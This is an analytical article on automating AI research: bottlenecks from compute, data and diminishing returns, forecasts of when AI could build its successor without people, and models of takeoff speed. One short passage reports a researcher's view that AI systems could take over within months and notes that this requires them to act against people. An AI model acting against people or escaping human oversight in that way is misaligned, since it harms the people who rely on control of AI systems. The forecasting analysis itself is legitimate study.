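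A gap of this kind has appeared in ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents to 180 per cent. But the extra coding led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

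A rise of 180 per cent means 2.8 times as many commits. If commits measured coding speed exactly, Amdahl's formula would give 30 per cent more releases if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind each release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. Commits are a poor measure of speed, so this is only a rough guide to how much the other steps matter.

Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when it is below 1, so adding more of one soon achieves little. A value of 0.25 means that AI's help with coding is worth much less without more human effort on the rest of the job.

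An AI laboratory may turn more of its code into results than an app developer does, because it can use a better training method without finding customers for it. But it has its own slow steps, including experiments and human review.

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the share of work AI can speed up does not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the tasks of AI research are complements, but each advance in technology shrinks the share that only people can do. If the human share of the original time fell from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the ceiling on the speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 and then 40. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the gain also depends on the share of tasks AI performs, along with its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

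This reply is sound, but it depends on how quickly the last human tasks disappear. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show AI taking a larger part in most of the company's research, with a person still involved in all of the work. They give little evidence of how long the remaining human steps will last. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could do every human task and still have to wait for chips.

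### Not enough chips for experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace experimental compute. The following illustration shows how much the answer matters when the supply of chips is fixed. It assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight in research.

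| Research labour, compared with the start | Research effort if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, adding AI researchers without adding compute cannot more than double research effort, whereas at 2 effort keeps rising with labour. The formula for the 0.5 column has the same form as Amdahl's law with p = 0.5.

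Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, better software alone can produce explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, explosive growth depends on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

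To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

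Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, realistic tests of new ideas may need more compute too, so a laboratory could own more chips every year and still run no more useful experiments. The price of an experiment near the size of the frontier model rose faster than wages. In this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

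Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are too weak to show which is correct. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

The figures for research compute are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Different definitions may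 explain some of the gap. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results.

Laboratories could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI labour instead of human labour to make it cheaper. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

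People who doubt that chips will be a serious limit expect AI to get more out of each experiment. If a laboratory can predict how a method will perform at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't remove the limit, and AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Ordinary gains in algorithmic efficiency don't help either, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful by the same factor.

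AI might also choose its experiments better. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) describes research as a search for the highest point in a hidden landscape. If the heights of neighbouring points are unrelated, only more tests will help, but if the landscape has some structure, a clever researcher can infer a lot from a few tests. AI research seems to have some structure, since scaling laws use small training runs to predict the results of large ones fairly well over a limited range. But the most valuable improvements may be those whose full benefit appears only in large models.

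### Methods that pay off at large scale

An earlier study estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. They trained small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed.

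Most of the changes gave a gain of less than a factor of 2. Together they gave a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. This fits badly with a more optimistic statement about Anthropic's strategy, quoted by Willison, that methods of this kind are "compute multipliers" that "stack" and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself.

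Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing efficiency in methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains in their reconstruction. The reconstruction totals 3,360, which leaves part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

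Part of what people have called algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using the same algorithms on ever larger computers. If so, a laboratory that automated its research but stopped adding chips would lose that part of its progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 100. Better methods would pile up unused until the laboratory had enough compute to benefit from them.

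The historical finding can also support the opposite conclusion, that progress could speed up without more compute. Had a laboratory still been using LSTMs in 2023, discovering the Transformer would have brought most of that 352-fold gain at once, on the chips it already owned. A frontier laboratory in 2026 has a great deal of compute, so if a comparably better architecture exists, automated researchers could find it without waiting for more. The history suggests that such discoveries are rare, but it doesn't suggest that they need frontier-sized experiments. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing how performance changed with size in models of at most 29 million weights.

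Those small models are also the study's main weakness, because its most important numbers are extrapolated far beyond the range it tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* places questions about these algorithms on a spectrum, from abstract ones that matter greatly to concrete ones that researchers can answer but whose relevance is doubtful. Evidence on the concrete question of where past gains came from only partly bears on the abstract question of whether future gains could sustain a takeoff with no new chips.

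### Data that people have to make

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include all progress that growth in compute does not explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this includes better data, which makes "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks data accounts for a large part of this progress. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks people use to test models.

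Much of this data is expensive to produce. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers, and they commission imitation websites where agents can practise. In 2025 Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. If progress depends on experts writing down what they know, adding automated researchers won't speed it up much unless they can replace the experts. Millidge saw the need for so much human effort as a reason to expect general AI somewhat later.

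He admitted that he was arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new models on old and new data to see where the gains came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind, which combined representative model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times as much compute would have, and better models as much as using 3.7 times as much.

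The experiment used very small training runs, where data quality may matter more because a small model has much less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one. Researchers also designed many improvements to models to make very large training runs possible, and a small run doesn't measure that benefit. The finding does not contradict the one about scale, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, where better data may help less than it does on benchmark questions. They also left data selection out of their totals because its effect was too uncertain.

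Data would hold back automated research only if AI could not improve the data. The data study reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that many past improvements to training data look like ones automated researchers could find by filtering the data differently and testing the resulting models. But filtering can only select from a finite stock of text, and Cunningham and colleagues regard it as a one-time boost. They see more room for improvement in post-training, where AI systems could help design new tasks for models to practise on. Such tasks work best when a program can check the answers, so this argument is more convincing for mathematics and programming than for work that experts have to judge.

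### Running out of easy improvements

Agents that do find improvements may soon exhaust the ones within their reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks quickly but can reach only the low apples. People pick slowly but can reach them all. In the simplest version of the model,

apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

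where λ is the share of apples the robot can reach, h is human effort multiplied by its effectiveness, and a is the same for the robot. The robot's effort appears only in the first term, so it never affects the high apples.

Suppose the robot can reach 60 per cent of the apples and picks five times as effectively as people for the same money. The next table uses a human picking rate of 0.1 per unit of spending.

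| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 82% | 62% |
| 5 units | 61% | 45% |
| 10 units | 37% | 40% |
| 20 units | 14% | 40% |

The robot is well ahead at first, then stalls. With 10 units to spend, the best plan gives the robot about 3.6 and people the rest, which leaves only 26 per cent of the apples. But once the robot has finished, people have a head start and still make progress at the same percentage rate as before.

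In this pattern, each new generation of agents produces a jump, and then progress returns to the human rate until a more capable generation arrives. In the usual models of automated research, better AI raises the rate of progress permanently. Cunningham and Shetty think the jumps would be hard to see in practice because companies release models so often and each human discovery gives the agents new things to improve.

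Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AI systems find small improvements more readily than major ones. Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon, an optimizer devised by humans, cut training time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in his field, where AI helped to solve about fifty of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest ones, and left about six hundred unsolved.

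Other results show that easy improvements can be valuable. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, made an important part of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster. It also recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power through better scheduling.

Cunningham and Shetty try to measure how far an agent can get by the amount of professional labour that would produce the same gain. Their estimate is rough, at about a week in one passage and around a month in another. Running the agent for longer, or running a second copy, would not double that amount of labour. METR's later speedrun test, in which the best agent stalled after a gain of about 1.5 per cent, supports this.

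Diminishing returns within one generation would not prevent acceleration if each generation were much more capable than the last. In the model, the process sustains itself if doubling the agents' time horizon leads to improvements that more than double the horizon of their successors. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' abilities. The model also ignores the help that agents give human researchers, which could speed up the researchers' work too.

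*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the wider literature, is more optimistic about diminishing returns. It cites a study of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. All are above 1, the threshold for progress to speed up in a fully automated laboratory that is not short of compute. The review warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. Such estimates also come from research by people, who can make the harder discoveries left after the easy ones are gone, and they may not hold for AI systems that can't.

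### Getting better at only some things

AI improves fastest at tasks whose results it can check, so its contribution to AI research will probably be uneven. In the previous section's example, two training processes cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once the process is three times as efficient, it accounts for only a quarter of the remaining cost, so another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by about 0.25 per cent. Once it is nine times as efficient, the gain falls to about 0.1 per cent. Even if the agents remain as productive as before, each improvement they make contributes less to the next model.

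Some processes also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Agents that spent a year speeding up such programs could produce a burst of progress and then run out of improvements to make. To keep progress accelerating, they would have to improve other parts of training, such as architectures, where ideas take longer and cost more to test.

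Faster progress in AI research also might not speed up progress in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe a scenario in which only narrow capabilities accelerate. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems and improve methods in computational chemistry, while making slow progress in fields with messier data and no quick test of success.

This would limit the effect on the economy, but the limit might not last. An AI system that was good only at optimisation might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning after release. Either discovery could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but they also think these systems may remain weak at the kind of research such breakthroughs require.

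Rapid change across society faces further obstacles. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people who predict it are imagining a self-improving economy. Better models would still have to work through factories, firms and other institutions that move at human speed. Even with much better robots, it would be very difficult to remove people from the whole physical and digital economy. This is a reason to doubt a sudden transformation of the economy more than fast progress inside a laboratory.

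### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which models keep improving their successors, gains that grow with each round, and no friction that makes the process less efficient. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

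One obstacle is that agents do best with a single score to improve, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower error on a test set isn't always more useful. Lambert thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He compares current hopes with the enthusiasm around 2017–2022 for "AutoML", software that automatically searched for good architectures and settings. AutoML never changed his job, though he expects language models to do more.

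He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. He thinks having agents assign the tasks would not solve the problem for long, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did converge in this way, but giving each a different starting direction helped, so a simple change in organisation can recover some of the loss.

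Disputes over resources are the remaining source of friction. Lambert writes that early gains came from local improvements that cost less than $1 million a day to pursue, but frontier research uses billions of dollars of computing power, and people will keep arguing about who gets it and which projects to back. He expects these disputes to slow improvement only slightly, but thinks they make it unlikely that a company would let AI models run such large experiments entirely by themselves.

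Lambert wrote this in 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. That estimate is some evidence against a straight line, though his view allows for a single step up to a faster pace. He predicted a year or more of rapid progress as laboratories applied AI throughout their work, followed by a levelling off because automated optimisation won't produce the next major change of approach, as reasoning models were. It would be strong evidence against him if an agent discovered such a change, rather than just optimising existing methods faster.

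### Which obstacles set a limit, and which only cost time?

To distinguish caps from delays, suppose that AI research labour became free and unlimited while the number of chips stayed the same. Any obstacle that still limited the pace of research would be a cap. Tasks that only people can do would be a cap if their share never shrank, but AI has been taking over more of the work each year, so they look more like a source of delay. Shortages of expert-written data are probably also a source of delay, at least where AI can generate and check its own practice problems. Diminishing returns to agents last until the next generation of models, and become a cap only if successive generations bring smaller and smaller gains.

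Political opposition and shortages of money or electricity would also mostly delay progress, though possibly for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion. Progress would face a firmer limit if spending on AI research outgrew what the economy could support.

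Compute is the most plausible limit on how much progress can speed up, because thinking alone can't produce chips, and the arguments against this limit require AI to keep learning more from each experiment. If compute did become the limit, progress would continue, but its pace would depend increasingly on growth in the chip supply rather than growth in AI labour. Revenue from better models could still pay for more chips, but the supply could grow only as fast as factories and power stations could be built.

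How high the cap is remains uncertain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most one divided by the initial weight of compute. Greenblatt's rough formula gives compute a weight of 0.45, which would cap progress at about 2.2 times the normal pace. METR's best guess is that AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that figure rose well above 2.2 without faster growth in compute, that would be good evidence that AI labour can replace experiments more easily than this calculation assumes.

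## How soon could AI build its successor unaided, and how fast would progress be then?

Even if we knew when AI could do all of AI R&D, we would not know how fast progress would be afterwards. A laboratory might automate its research in 2028 and then speed up only slowly, because training runs would still take months. It might also speed up a great deal while people were still doing part of the work, a possibility that METR thought Anthropic had overlooked. Forecasts of the date are also hard to compare, because forecasters are predicting different events.

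### Dates for different events

Several people close to the field have given dates since May 2026. Clark (2026) estimated the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without people, in his newsletter *Import AI 455*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at research projects that would take a person months. Its co-authors include Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

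Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave dates for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. thezvi gave odds for the same event in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

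| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates AI R&D projects that take months | Mid-2028, from "tentative extrapolations" |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (a target) |
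| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

OpenAI has not given a probability of meeting its target, though The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it. OpenAI could meet the target while people still chose the projects and did some of the research.

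The order of Clark's event and the superhuman AI researcher is harder to predict, and either could come first. Clark's event requires that people do none of the work, but the successor could be only slightly better than its predecessor and could cost more than one that people had helped to build. A superhuman AI researcher has to outdo the best people, but people and AI working together might still outdo AI alone, so a company could have such a system and still employ human researchers.

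Different definitions therefore don't explain why the AI Futures Project expects its event about a year earlier than Clark expects his. When the forecasts were made explains more. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which is close to Clark's view. The group changed its forecast after METR published its report on Anthropic in November.

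Clark's own wording also varies. He first describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and later a model that is able to train one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same forecast as a more than 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its successor. A company might have a model with this ability and never let it do the whole job, so forecasts of when a model will be able to train its successor should give earlier dates than forecasts of when one will actually do so.

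Some reactions to METR's report concern a possible AI takeover. According to thezvi, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. That would require much more than automated research, including that the systems act against people and succeed.

### Clark's reasons

Clark based his forecast on public evidence, mainly how fast models have improved on tests of research skills. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent by December 2025. On MLE-Bench, which uses old machine-learning competitions, the top score rose from 16.9 per cent in October 2024 to 64.4 per cent in February 2026.

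Agents had further to go on PostTrainBench, where they try to improve small open models at particular tasks. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in spring 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had released. Clark expects such scores to keep rising, as they have on older tests.

Clark concludes that AI may already be able to do nearly all of the engineering. He is less sure about research, and gives only a 30 per cent chance for 2027 because he thinks AI development needs some creative insight, which models have not yet shown in a major way. One of his examples of such insight is "Move 37", a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go ten years earlier. He says no more impressive example has replaced it since, and takes this as a weak sign against his own forecast. But he also thinks laboratories make most of their progress through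 methodical scaling and repair, so even an uncreative AI might advance the field, though more slowly.

Clark writes that if AI has not built its successor unaided by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. This is too strong, since his own odds leave a 40 per cent chance that it won't happen by then. A shortage of chips, a deliberate slowdown or a company's decision to keep its researchers could also delay it. He expects a demonstration on a smaller model sooner, within a year or two, because frontier models cost far more and are the work of many people.

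### From time horizons to dates

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, usually the version with a 50 per cent success rate. A forecaster can plot the horizon against the models' release dates, work out how long it takes to double, choose a horizon long enough to imply automated research, and extend the trend until it reaches that length.

In Clark's summary, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled roughly every 7 months over the longer history, but Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. The next table projects the horizon from 12 hours in February 2026 under different doubling times, counting a month's work as 167 hours.

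| Doubling time | A month's work | Six months' work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Early 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

Chan and colleagues' date of mid-2028 for projects that take months therefore allows for the recent trend to slow. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, gave "under a decade" for much the same event if trends held, a range broad enough to include every date in the table.

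A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for work that nobody checks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. If it completes half of all 12-hour tasks, it would complete 90 per cent of tasks that take 1.8 hours and 99 per cent of tasks that take about ten minutes. Requiring a 90 per cent success rate would delay each date in the table by 2.7 doublings, or between 8 and 19 months. The delay might be shorter because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

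The test also has few long tasks, because somebody has to design them and pay skilled people to spend days on them. The estimates for the newest models depend on the few tasks that are still hard for them, and nobody has observed a trend for tasks that take several months. Changing the tasks can change the trend. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in the latest version of the test, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the estimated pace of progress became much faster as a result.

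That post puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its median forecast is that AGI, or general human-level AI, will arrive in three years. But it predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets rewards for success. Laboratories could increase the computing used for this very quickly while it was a small share of their total, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large share.

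The most serious weakness is that METR's tasks have clear goals that a person or program can check. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for a research project but gave up on good ideas far too early. An agent with a six-month time horizon on well-specified tasks might still choose the wrong project. The trend is a reasonable guide to when AI could carry out long research assignments, but not to when it could decide what to research.

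### Why the AI Futures Project moved its date to 2027

In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. METR's report implied a speedup of 1.7 times for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts by several methods, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

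| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its R&D | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

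The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the effect of automation on later progress, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. It also usually sets the research taste of current AI systems higher, at about the level of a median human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also require the model's runs to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date moves later.

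Nearly all of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company, including staff's self-reports and ratings by the company's own models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The forecast is also sensitive to METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the overall pace is 1.3 times the earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, its own effect would be a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so this result would not be surprising.

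Keeping only the runs that match an unlikely observation is risky. If the observation had less than a 4 per cent chance under the model, some of the model's settings may have been too cautious, in which case the filter corrects them. But the model's structure may be wrong, or the observation mistaken, and then the remaining runs are no more reliable than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

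METR did not forecast a date for full automation. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further by default.

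A date in 2027 is therefore possible, but the case for calling it probable depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. thezvi similarly puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 25 researchers explained their expectations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

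Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally run whole cycles of research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

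Participants disagreed most about how clear the path was. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought they could get there by steadily improving existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought having the ideas would be harder. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can easily generate many of both.

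Company researchers attributed the divide to having seen fast progress themselves and watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture in which criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't show which group forecasts better.

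One company researcher extrapolated time horizons, as many forecasters do, assuming that they double every four months and need about five more doublings to reach 40 hours. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. A doctoral student suggested a more demanding milestone, in which an AI system proposes a new approach to post-training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. The Amazon system in *A-Evolve-Training* worked with a model of that size in 2026, but it improved existing methods rather than inventing a new one.

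Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view thought companies would keep AI with strong research abilities for internal use, and a fifth thought they would release it. The paper's abstract gives 17 of 25 for a somewhat broader question. Keeping such AI internal could deny competitors the advantage and save scarce chips for a company's own research. The Indian Express reports that the gains METR found at Anthropic in 2026 came from unreleased models, so outsiders who rely on public releases would probably notice a takeoff late.

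The survey is more useful for its explanations of the disagreement than for its percentages, because the sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' answers for the charts. The interviews took place just before the faster progress that METR dates from October 2025, so some participants may have changed their minds.

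### How to measure the speed of a takeoff

People measure takeoff speed in at least three ways. They may count the months between two milestones, such as a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that surpasses people at everything. They may compare the rate of progress with an earlier rate, as METR did when it found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Or they may ask how many years of progress at the old rate fit into one year.

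The last measure depends on what a year of progress means. Rodriguez gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which in late 2023 was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search for information. By late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire application similar to Slack. Fitting ten years of progress at that rate into one would mean five such changes in twelve months, if one can add up such different abilities at all.

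### Davidson and Houlden's model of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden used this measure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published in August 2025. They assume that AI can already do all of AI R&D, and ask how much progress would follow from better software alone. Their simulation has four main inputs:

- the initial speed-up when a laboratory puts the automated researchers to work
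- the return to research, which determines whether progress then gets faster or slower
- the distance to the limits of software, beyond which no further improvement is possible on the same chips
- the loss from having many researchers work in parallel.

The simulation follows the software loop step by step until progress fades or approaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden run it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

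They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would happen in less than a year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means what chips and software together produce in a year at recent rates, but the explosion would have to produce it from software alone. Any growth in the supply of chips would add further progress.

Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much faith in its specific numbers. Their estimate of the limits of software is especially speculative. They asked various people how far efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a later discussion, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater than the range they had used, so they should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions.

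The paper reports an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in software efficiency might allow 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable but only four times as fast. A laboratory that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would then have 30 million superintelligent ones.

### How the pace might become ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues give a simpler calculation that readers can check. They assume a fully automated laboratory with all the computing power and data it needs, and use Jones's equation, in which λ measures the benefit from more research labour and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Averages from three areas of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

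Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about nine doublings, or about 17 months.

The calculation depends on a surprisingly high value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers working at the same time normally duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the obstacles to an explosion. The next table keeps their ratio of λ to β, about 1.39, but lowers both numbers. The lower rows are an illustration and do not come from their paper.

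| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 18% shorter | About 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 9% shorter | About 44 months |

Even if progress does accelerate after full automation, it could take a year and a half or nearly four years to become ten times as fast. The return to research is also uncertain, and in two of the three areas its 90 per cent range extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. Chan and colleagues add that existing estimates may be too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. But the estimates may also be too low, since most of them ignore gains from post-training.

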